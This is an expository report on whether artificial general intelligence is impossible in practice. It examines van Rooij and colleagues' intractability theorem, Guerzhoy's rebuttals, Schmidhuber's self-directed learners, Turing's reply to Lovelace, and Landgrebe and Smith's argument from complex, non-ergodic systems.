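# Whether artificial general intelligence is impossible in practice: the skeptics' arguments and the reply from builders of self-directed learning systems

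## What the skeptics deny and what the builders claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of cognitive work people can do, including work nobody prepared it for. Several large artificial intelligence (AI) companies are trying to build one, and in September 2026 two prominent executives announced that it had arrived. Some researchers think nobody will ever build it. Most of these skeptics accept that such a machine could exist, but deny that anyone can obtain the knowledge, time or computing power needed to build it.

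Two statements from the autumn of 2024 show the disagreement. In September, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) published what they presented as a mathematical proof about building AGI by machine learning, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, and called the task "possible in principle but provably infeasible". Eight weeks later, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2024) told a lay audience, in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, that there are AIs that set their own goals and that "they have existed in my lab for decades". He compared them to babies, who find out how the world works by inventing experiments and learn rather little from their parents.

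The two statements do not quite contradict each other. Schmidhuber said that his laboratory had housed a kind of machine that he expects to become smarter than any machine that only imitates people. He did not say that it had housed an AGI, and in the same talk he conceded that no AI-driven robot can do what a twelve-year-old can do with a football. The dispute is therefore over whether his approach leads to AGI at all.

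### Four claims that sound alike

"AGI is impossible" can mean at least four things:

1. AGI is impossible in principle. No machine could have general intelligence, whatever its size and however long it ran.
2. AGI is impossible in practice. Such a machine could exist, but nobody could build it with obtainable knowledge, time and resources.
3. Today's methods will not reach AGI. Other methods might.
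4. AGI will not come soon.

This report covers whether artificial general intelligence is impossible in practice. It does not further discuss arguments from consciousness or the physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem (that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable), because these concern possibility in principle.

The difference matters because an answer to one claim often fails to address another. Skeptics are often told that brains are physical and computers can simulate physical things, so a computer can do what a brain does. Van Rooij and her colleagues can accept this. They grant for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, which means that a program with human-like behavior exists, but they deny that an engineer could find it. They take their motto, "Flying pigs are also possible in principle", from the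 philosopher Jerry Fodor. A second skeptical work, Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), is closer to the border between impossibility in practice and impossibility in principle. Its thesis is that AGI is impossible, and "not merely distant or difficult", because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems an engineer would have to model.

Schmidhuber accepts a version of the claim about methods. He said that machines that cannot set their own goals will not become as smart as machines that can. But he has spent his career resisting the claim about dates. In the 1980s, his fellow students told him that nobody could build an AI smarter than a human within his lifetime. He answers that the price of computing, by his figures, falls tenfold every five years, and so a millionfold in thirty. That is a fair reply to the claim that AGI will not come soon.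 It is much weaker against a problem that takes twice as much computation for every unit added to its size, since a millionfold gain then allows about twenty more units.

The skeptics switch between claims too. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is about what any feasible procedure can do, at any date, but they also use it to make a forecast about systems built "within the next few decades or so".

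### What would count as a refutation

Building an AGI would refute all four claims at once, but it is hard to tell when someone has built one. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, according to 吴's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026). Van Rooij and colleagues define it as a system that can apply arbitrary beliefs to arbitrary new problems. Their example is a person who plays chess, works out why the opponent has stormed out of the room, and years later puts the scene in a novel.

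A machine that did most paid jobs better than people do, but went wrong in odd situations that any adult would handle, would refute the practical-impossibility claim under OpenAI's definition but not under the cognitive scientists' definition. Van Rooij and colleagues already call such a machine a "decoy". Conversely, a machine exactly as flexible and competent as an ordinary person would meet the cognitive scientists' definition but fail OpenAI's test, because it would outperform hardly anyone.

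After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. ARC Prize runs a test in which a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments. The model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize called this important progress but declined to call it AGI.

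A similar dispute arose earlier, in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in the language model GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people in that dispute largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a serious attempt to settle the matter with a better definition. Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no such one-sentence definition can work. "Human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ and routinely fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. "Able to solve any problem" is too strict, because no computer can solve every problem. The best-known exception is deciding,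 for any given program, whether it will ever stop.

Majumdar instead treats generality as a relation. He writes AGI(*A* | *T*, μ, Π, *B*), meaning that the agent *A* is general relative to a family of tasks *T*, a distribution μ (the pattern of probabilities from which the tasks come), a measure of performance Π and a budget *B* of computing, memory, time and data. A short proof shows that the distribution matters. Suppose an agent scores higher on one task than on another, and the pass mark lies between the two scores. The agent passes if μ puts all its weight on the first task and fails if μ puts it all on the second. A companion result shows that if the skeptic may choose any mix of tasks, the best average score an agent can guarantee is its score on its worst task.

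The mathematics here is slight, and few would call performance on a "distribution" of one task general. The result also doesn't count against machines in particular, because people have tasks they do worst at too. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about people and concludes that a definition based on human abilities cannot be called general at all. Still, the result is a good reason for both sides to specify which tasks they mean, how often each comes up, and what resources it takes. Van Rooij and colleagues do most of this, since their theorem specifies a distribution of things people might do in the situations they might face. Schmidhuber does not do so in his talk, where he describes an "artificial scientist" that solves all the problems he cannot solve himself.

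### Examples, rewards and goals

Both sides are talking about machines that learn, and they have different kinds of learning in mind.

The most common kind of machine learning is training on examples. The learner receives situations paired with suitable responses and adjusts itself until its own responses come close to them. In a neural network, the usual learner today, many simple units are joined by connections of different numerical strengths, and training raises some strengths and lowers others. The aim is to perform well on new cases from the same distribution. A language model learns this way from text, by predicting what comes next. Schmidhuber was referring to this kind of learning when he spoke of AIs that "slavishly imitate" what people have taught them.

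In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, observes what follows and receives a numerical reward. By trial and error, without being given the right response, it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) describe a goal as an internal representation of a state of affairs to bring about, with the reward depending on both the goal and what happened. Pushing a cup to the left edge of a table earns a reward if the goal was "cup on the left" but not if it was "cup on the right". One learner can therefore practice many skills.

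A learner's goal can come from an engineer or from the environment the engineer built. The learner can also generate the goal itself while running, for example by choosing a cup position slightly beyond those it has already managed to reach. Sigaud and colleagues call an agent *autotelic* if its goals come entirely from such an internal process. They also describe a mixed case, the teachable agent, which generates goals but lets other agents influence them, roughly as a child takes suggestions.

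Schmidhuber's claim needs two qualifications. First, although no person gives the machine its self-generated goals, a person wrote the rule it uses to pick them. Second, as Sigaud and colleagues note, an agent that sets its own goals (an "autotelic" agent) may keep choosing from the same small set forever, so this ability does not guarantee breadth.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The dispute is much older than machine learning. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In the same passage she warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers. Van Rooij and colleagues open their own discussion with that warning, substituting "AI" for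 the engine.

Turing (1950) gave the classic answer to Lovelace's remark, in several parts of unequal strength. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the remark fitted the evidence Lovelace had but did not rule out a machine that learns. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that originated things.

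Turing next considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because his calculations of what they would do were hurried and slipshod. People who find this impossible, he argued, assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He also described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones. These examples show that the user had not worked out the answer, but not that the machine originated anything. Turing expected that complaint and did not claim to have settled it.

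Turing gave his better reply at the end of the paper. He estimated that sixty programmers working at his own pace might need fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation. He proposed instead to write a simple program comparable to a child's mind and then educate it, partly through signals of reward and punishment. These were meant to make the machine more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward and less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. If the plan worked, the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine. It would then seem strange to insist that the machine did only what someone knew how to order it to do.

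But some of the rules in such a machine do stay fixed. Turing asked how learning could change a machine's rules if rules govern everything it does. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and he suggested a parallel with the United States Constitution. A modern follower of Lovelace can object that people wrote the permanent rules. Turing's child machine also had a teacher who chose its lessons. Schmidhuber's machines are supposed to choose their own, which removes one more thing that people had to supply, but people still write the permanent rules.

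### Where the skeptics place the barrier

Turing shifted the question from what people can program to what a machine can learn, and most modern skepticism also concerns learning. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a workshop paper by Guerzhoy (2026), translates well-known skeptical arguments into terms from the theory of computation. It addresses only the claim that language models cannot produce language at a human level, but its classification is useful more widely.

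A skeptic may argue that the task is *uncomputable*, so no computer could do it even with unlimited time. Guerzhoy puts Penrose in this group and, more doubtfully, Lovelace, whose objection was at least as much about what people know how to order a machine to do. A second argument is that the task is computable but *intractable*, because the computation needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no feasible computer could handle large cases. A third is that a particular kind of machine cannot *represent* the solution, however it is trained. For instance, a program that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length. A fourth is that the machine could represent the solution but could not *learn* it from a feasible amount of data. A fifth is that the whole idea is a *category error*, because producing language is not computation.

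Guerzhoy's main finding is that a surprising number of arguments turn out to be about learnability. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a case in 2022 that Guerzhoy reads as saying that human-level language needs an internal model of the world and that language models have none. Theorems about neural networks suggest that a large enough network could contain such a model, but whether training on text would ever produce one remains open. The finding depends partly on Guerzhoy's convention of treating any claim that a language model lacks some mechanism as a claim about learning unless there is reason not to. The convention is still reasonable, because the theorems suggest that a large enough network could contain the missing mechanism.

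Claims about learning have the merit that experience can refute them. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the language model GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals", saw it fail, and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3, released the same year, could do such sums. Guerzhoy leaves open whether GPT-3 had learned something like a model of the world or whether the task had merely needed a bigger network, but either way the prediction was wrong. No experiment of this kind could refute the claim that language is not computation.

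The proof by van Rooij and colleagues is the most ambitious of the claims about learning because it is meant to cover every learning method, including those not yet invented. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Guerzhoy replies that it proves a result about learning in general but nothing specific to human behavior.

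## The argument that human-like behavior cannot be learned in feasible time

Van Rooij and colleagues build their proof around an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to make a human-like AI by machine learning. They deliberately make her task easier than a real engineer's. She can keep collecting samples of what people do in different situations, and her data contain no errors, bias or irrelevant material. Real engineers train on text scraped from the internet, often without knowing who wrote it or why. Dr. Ingenia is also given any learning method she wants, present or future. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thinking is a computation, so she knows that the program she wants exists.

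They ask little of her in return. Her program only has to act like a person slightly more often than random choice would, and her training only has to produce such a program some of the time. They reason that if even this is infeasible, the real task, with messy data and a higher standard, must be too.

### The formal problem

The authors call Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. She receives a number *K* and a way of drawing samples from a distribution *D*. Each sample is a pair (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person might do in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones. She must find a program, of length at most *K*, for an algorithm *A*. With probability at least δ(*n*), the algorithm has to satisfy

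Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The symbols mean the following:

- *n* is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation, so it measures how complex the situations are.
- *K* is the memory available for the program. Ingenia can buy more, but then she faces the same problem with a larger *K*.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B*ₛ contains those that people might display in situation *s*. The bars mean "the number of".
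- Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] is the probability that, in a freshly drawn situation, the algorithm does something a person might do.
- |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is chance level. If there are sixteen possible behaviors and people might display four of them, a random pick looks human a quarter of the time.
- ε(*n*) is the margin by which the algorithm must beat chance, and δ(*n*) is the probability that training yields such an algorithm at all.

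Both ε and δ must be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d* once *n* is large. With *n* = 1,000 and *d* = 2, this minimum is one in a million.

The argument puts few limits on the kind of program Ingenia can look for. Her programming language must at least be able to express simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines, although the authors think human thought needs more. She may also limit her search to programs that run quickly, so any difficulty lies in finding the program, not in running it.

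### Why some problems are out of reach

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in "polynomial time", meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. By contrast, a method whose running time doubles with every added bit needs about one second for 30 bits at a billion steps a second, 36 years for 60 bits, and 3,000 times the age of the universe for 100 bits, or about a dozen letters of text.

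Human situations are much longer than that. In a press release on ScienceBlog, van Rooij gave the example of a conversation, in which a person may need to recall something said fifteen minutes, a year or half a lifetime ago.

The usual evidence that a problem is intractable is indirect. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of deciding whether a map can be colored with three colors so that no two neighboring regions match. A fast method that worked for every map could be converted into a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Problems with this property are called NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any of them.

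### How the proof works

According to the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable. To prove it, van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable. They admit that Perfect-vs-Chance is "somewhat unnatural" and has no special connection to human thought.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, you can draw samples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. You also receive a number *k* and a promise that one of two things is true:

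1. Some efficient program of size at most *k* predicts *y* from *x* perfectly.
2. No program of size at most *k*, fast or slow, predicts *y* with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

The extra term in the second case shrinks very fast as *n* grows. With *n* = 10,000 and *c* = 1/2, it is 1/2^100. So either a short program gets everything right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and anyone making the argument has to specify which.

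Perfect-vs-Chance is hard even though its two cases are very different. When a perfect program exists, there may be something like 2^*k* candidates to search, and the *y*'s can look like noise until you find the right one. The intractability result comes from a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, who proved that learning programs of limited size is NP-hard.

Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method *M* for AI-by-Learning. The proof applies *M* to Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings *x* as "situations" and the bits *y* as "behaviors", and setting *K* equal to *k*. With two possible behaviors, a random guess is right half the time. The procedure is to run *M* on the samples, count how often the resulting program is right on fresh samples, repeat this many times, and keep the best program. If that program clearly beats chance, the answer is "case 1", and otherwise it is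 "case 2".

In case 1 a good program exists, so each run of *M* has a non-negligible probability of finding one that beats chance. If *M* succeeds only once in 10,000 runs, then 100,000 runs will almost certainly include a success. Checking is also fast, since tens of thousands of samples are enough to detect a margin of one percentage point. In case 2 no program of the size *M* produces can beat chance by a detectable amount. The procedure is therefore fast and nearly always right. Since no fast procedure can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, *M* cannot exist.

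Guerzhoy notes that arguments like this one depend on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, the assumption that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly. The procedure above uses random samples and has a small chance of error, so the proof needs the stronger assumption that even randomized methods of this kind cannot solve all such problems quickly (NP ⊄ BPP). Both assumptions are widely believed but unproven.

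The proof also depends on the size limit. Case 2 rules out beating chance only for programs of size up to *k*. If *M* could return longer programs, one of them might beat chance even in case 2, and the test would no longer separate the cases. Strictly, the theorem is therefore about finding a program that fits into a given space. Engineers often use networks far larger than the task requires, which may make their problem easier.

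### From the theorem to "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude, among other things, that AGI is not inevitable. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed in practice must have a fast procedure that is guaranteed to find the target, and the theorem rules out such a procedure. This is a fair objection to people who call AGI inevitable, but it leaves open whether AGI could be built without a guarantee, since most engineering projects begin without one.

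The authors draw a stronger conclusion about existing systems. They argue that because every AI in use came from a fast procedure, or from a slow one that was cut short, none can have solved the learning problem, and each must go wrong in "exponentially many situations", however good it looks. This is why they call such systems decoys. They predict that rigorous tests will keep exposing the difference, and they cite cases in which careful testing overturned earlier claims of human-likeness. The prediction is hard to refute, though, because they write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough", so any test a machine passes can be dismissed as too easy.

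They argue that building a mind in pieces would not help either. If engineers could quickly build separate models of vision, language and planning, and quickly join them, they would have a fast procedure for building the whole, which would contradict the theorem. So either building some of the parts or joining them must be intractable. Even a single capacity such as language or reasoning is intractable, they add, because it has to cope with an unlimited range of situations.

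In 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the argument for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They were worried about researchers who want to replace human participants in experiments with AI systems. They treat the theorem as settled and write that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They softened one claim before publication, from AI systems "cannot possibly approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable way" in the preprint to "cannot realistically" do so in any reliable "domain-general" way in the article. In a footnote to the preprint, they also allow that AI may mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks.

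For routes other than machine learning, van Rooij and Guest rely on *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* (2021), which Patricia Rich wrote with de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij. The paper models the task of a scientist who observes a system's behavior and tries to infer which processes could produce it. Van Rooij and Guest cite it for the claim that generating theories of the mind is itself intractable. If so, engineers could not expect cognitive science to provide a design to build from.

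### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied in a 2024 preprint that appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. A retitled version, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), argues that the letter *D* stands for two different things. Where the problem is introduced, *D* is the distribution of what people do, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from.

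The switch matters when the proof runs *M* on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behavior very well might be useless on those samples, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

The proof works if *M* has to succeed on every such distribution, and Guerzhoy points out that the paper's appendix requires *M* to learn "regardless of the distribution". But then AI-by-Learning is the task of learning any function that is quick to compute. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can be expected to do this, and people can't do it either.

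Guerzhoy applies the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with the photographs as situations and the labels as behaviors. Every step still holds, because the proof uses no fact about *D* except that a fast program can sample from it. The proof therefore implies that learning to label ImageNet is intractable. Yet in 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a neural network that labeled the photographs well. Guerzhoy concludes that either the formal problem fails to capture what "intractable" should mean, or the proof is flawed, or someone has solved an intractable problem.

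Guerzhoy's second example is learning to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy for pictures of any size, yet the proof would make it intractable too. A defender of the proof therefore can't explain this example the way they might explain ImageNet, whose photographs have a fixed size. Because intractability concerns how the required computation grows with input size, they could argue that engineers solved only one manageable case of an intractable problem. The preprint's footnote about well-circumscribed tasks suggests a similar defense, but nothing in the proof depends on how narrow a task is.

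The mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the general problem is. Guerzhoy draws an analogy with SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. SAT is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method when every condition mentions at most two variables, so showing that a given list is hard requires examining that list. Similarly, the theorem shows that every fast learner fails on some distribution, but leaves open whether human behavior is a distribution on which they all fail.

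This also invalidates the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. The proof makes Ingenia's problem easier than the real task by giving her clean data and a low bar for success, but harder by requiring her method to cope with every distribution.

The low bar creates a further difficulty, because if *D* really is human behavior, a trivial program clears it. Chance level is exactly the average, across all behaviors in *B*, of the share of situations in which a person might display each one. So unless every behavior fits equally many situations, some behavior has an above-average share, and a program that always produces it will pass. People might shrug or say "Sorry?" in far more situations than they would recite the periodic table. Ingenia could find a suitable behavior just by counting.

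Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail even their low standard. This is very hard to believe because the standard is so low. They could raise it, and matching people closely in every sort of situation might well be infeasible, but showing this would require a new proof that uses some fact about people.

### Can the proof be repaired?

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behavior, which nobody has. Guerzhoy argues that this behavior is far from arbitrary. The scenes people look at have regular structure, and the moves they make in chess obey the rules of chess. Van Rooij had already stressed on social media that *D* is limited to distributions a fast process can generate, which is the nearest thing to a reply. Human behavior presumably meets this condition if human thinking is tractable, but so do many things no person would do. For example, a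 fast program can produce gibberish as often as grammatical sentences, or scramble its input with a cryptographic function that nobody can feasibly reverse.

Another possible repair is to show that some human behavior is itself hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, including encryption algorithms, so some of what they do may be as hard to learn as a cipher is to break. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They use pen and paper, and learning may become easy if the data include what they write down. Leaving those notes out makes the problem artificial. No machine can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but neither can another person, so this failure wouldn't count against a machine's intelligence. The low bar is a problem here too, because a program could fail on every encrypted message and still beat chance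 overall.

The original authors do not seem to have published an answer to these objections. The 2026 article for psychologists repeats the theorem without discussing the objections. Guerzhoy leaves open whether human behavior can be learned in feasible time.

### The assumptions a learner starts with

Whether human-like behavior can be learned depends heavily on what a learner assumes before it sees any data. If every possible rule connecting inputs to outputs were equally likely, past examples would not help predict the next output, because for every rule that fits the examples and continues with 0, another fits them equally well and continues with 1. The "no free lunch" theorems formalize this by showing that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

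A learner that does well must therefore favor some answers over others from the start, and this built-in bias must suit the problems it is given. Researchers call it an inductive bias. The network that learned ImageNet in 2012 was convolutional, meaning that it checks every part of a picture for the same small patterns. This suits photographs, because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture.

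Guerzhoy argues that any successor to the Ingenia proof would have to show that no feasible learner has an inductive bias that suits human behavior. Nobody has shown this. He does not say that the Ingenia proof itself goes wrong over inductive bias, and he concedes that people may never find a good enough bias.

Children acquire human behavior from limited experience, so at least one suitable bias exists, and a human brain can hold it. This is some evidence against the idea that human behavior is inherently unlearnable. It is much weaker evidence that engineers will find the bias, which evolution took a very long time to produce.

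### Learners that act in the world

Ingenia's learner only imitates examples, whereas Schmidhuber's self-directed machines act, observe the results and choose what to try next. Van Rooij and colleagues say their result covers such machines too, because Ingenia may use "any means or methods", not only machine learning.

The formal problem doesn't support such a broad reading. It lets Ingenia use her samples however she likes, but it gives her nothing else. The proof depends on this restriction because it runs her method on Perfect-vs-Chance, which supplies only samples. A method that needs a world to experiment in could not run on that problem.

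Choosing its own experiments can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a person accepts any price up to some whole-dollar limit between 1 and 1,000,000 dollars, and you want to find that limit exactly. If you can choose which prices to ask about, you can halve the range each time and finish in about twenty questions. If the prices come up at random instead, you may need on the order of a million. The theorem does not account for this ability to choose, though the ability does not make every problem easy.

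Ingenia's program also has a different goal from general intelligence, since it succeeds when it does what a person might do. A machine could be generally intelligent and fail this test, for instance by solving problems in ways no person would think of. The paper's own definition of AGI, which is about applying arbitrary beliefs to new problems, doesn't mention imitation.

A skeptic could adapt the theorem to self-directed machines by replacing "what a person might do" with "what would solve the problem" and letting the learner act. Some conceivable worlds would still defeat every fast learner, such as one where the only reward lies behind a lock with a 100-digit combination and no clues. This limits any claim that a self-directed machine could solve every problem, but it again concerns the worst possible world, and a machine only has to cope with the actual world.

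In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy raises a difficulty for extending the argument to every physical process. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds the first easier to believe, so he thinks a skeptic who assumes P ≠ NP may be begging the question. One can avoid both conclusions by denying that the task is intractable.

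Evolution did not learn from samples of human behavior, so its success does not conflict with the Ingenia theorem as formally stated, but it does count against the idea that no method could work. It is less clear how much this should encourage engineers, since evolution took billions of years across a whole planet.

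## The argument that minds are too complex to model

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program with human-like behavior exists and argue that nobody could find it. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think engineers would get stuck earlier, because nobody could obtain the mathematics such a program would have to implement. Landgrebe founded a German AI company, Cognotekt, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They published their case as a book in 2022, expanded it in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), and defended it against objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026).

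Some skeptics argue that no computer will ever reproduce human intelligence, however fast the hardware. They reason that a computer runs algorithms, that an algorithm carries out a mathematical model, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a complex system. Human intelligence, they say, comes from such a system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.

The argument depends on what counts as an "adequate" model. The philosopher Jonathan Simon quotes the book's definition in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024). A model is adequate, relative to a list of requirements, if an engineer can use it to build something that meets them. An adequate model can contain errors, as long as they don't affect whether the requirements are met. For example, a weather forecast can be adequate for deciding whether to carry an umbrella but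 not for planning an outdoor wedding next year.

### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith divide systems into two kinds. Explicit equations can capture the behavior of a "logic system", such as a computer or a well-run nuclear reactor. A reactor out of control is a complex system, and so are the weather, the stock market and every living thing. In a review of the book, Simon (2023) lists the seven properties that define complex systems:

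- **Evolution.** Parts come and go, new kinds of part appear, and the system's boundaries move.
- **Element-dependent interactions.** What happens between two parts depends on what kinds of part they are. Mass and velocity are enough to chart the interactions in a Newtonian system, but each protein in a cell has its own role.
- **Force overlay.** Several of the basic physical forces act at once.
- **Non-ergodicity.** Averages over the system's possible states do not predict the path it will take.
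- **Drivenness.** A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down.
- **Context dependence.** The border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing, and so do the states it can be in.
- **Chaos.** Tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that any one of these seven properties makes a system complex, and that organisms have all seven. The first claim is hard to reconcile with their view that complex systems have no adequate models. A refrigerator is driven, and a pendulum with a joint in the middle is chaotic, yet engineers model both well enough for most purposes. The argument must therefore depend on the properties occurring together or to an extreme degree.

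Simon accepts that these properties make modeling harder, but doubts that they always make it impossible. The motions of many bodies under gravity have no general exact solution either, yet NASA hit an asteroid 160 meters wide from seven million miles away and changed its path. He concedes that the solar system is an easy case because its parts stay the same, and nobody can forecast next month's weather as accurately.

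### The gamble that ruins most of its players

Of the seven properties, the 2026 paper relies most on non-ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel cases. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters.

Suppose a large number of players start with $100 each. In every round each player tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. After one round about half the players have $150 and half have $60, so the average is $105. The expected average keeps growing at this rate:

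½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

A player who gets one head and one tail, in either order, ends up with $100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = $90. That is a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,000, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents, and only about one player in seven has more than the initial $100. A few very lucky players pull the average up, so it is a poor guide for everyone else's plans.

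This can mislead a learning machine, because reinforcement learning is usually designed to maximize expected reward, which here favors playing. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) uses a coin-toss game of this kind to show that such a learner may adopt a policy that shrinks its wealth in the long run.

But replacing wealth with its logarithm solves the problem. Each head adds 0.405 to the logarithm and each tail subtracts 0.511, so it falls by about 0.053 a round on average, whether the average is taken across many players or over one player's long history. A player who can choose how much to stake, and who maximizes the growth of this logarithm, will risk a quarter of their wealth in each round and gain about 0.6% a round. A machine can also learn a suitable transformation from data. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that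 did this and then found a winning policy for the coin-toss game. The algorithm first needs a record of how returns develop over time, which limits where it can be used.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this kind of answer. They write that the gamble "does not generalise to real complex systems", because the gamble is regular and real complex systems lack recurring patterns. That may be so, but then the gamble supports their conclusion much less than it seems to, because it shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model. A lack of recurring patterns would defeat a modeler, but they need separate evidence that real complex systems lack them.

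### From the gamble to machine learning

The next step concerns training on examples. Suppose a learner has *n* examples, each a situation *x* with its correct answer *y*. Training looks for a program *f* that makes the average error on these examples small:

(1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong an answer is, and Σ means adding up over all the examples. Engineers use this average to estimate *f*'s error on new cases. The estimate is reliable if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. If the situations the system meets later differ in distribution from those in training, which is called a distribution shift, low training error doesn't guarantee low error on new cases. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, and that the shift is therefore always present and no sample of human behavior can ever be adequate.

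The skeptics are right about the guarantee. But the paper moves too quickly between distribution shift and non-ergodicity, which are different things. Its formal definition of ergodicity starts from a system whose probabilities stay the same over time. Such a system can be non-ergodic without its overall distribution shifting.

Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, give a simple example of a non-ergodic process. It produces either zeros forever or ones forever, each with probability one half. The average over many runs is one half, but no single run has that average. Even so, the process is trivial to predict once you have seen the first digit. More generally, a non-ergodic process with unchanging probabilities is a mixture of ergodic ones, and each run stays inside one of them. They point out that a learner only needs to predict how its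 own run continues. They also prove that if a certain amount of data is enough for each process in the mixture, the same amount is enough for the mixture.

Language models seem to exploit this. A text that starts out about Harry Potter usually stays about Harry Potter, so a large collection of texts resembles a mixture of many processes. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that any model that becomes good at predicting the next word in such data must also learn to infer from the preceding words which process is producing the text. They trained small networks on artificial sequences and found that the error fell with added context as their mathematics predicted. Non-ergodicity of this sort is therefore one reason language models adapt to their users.

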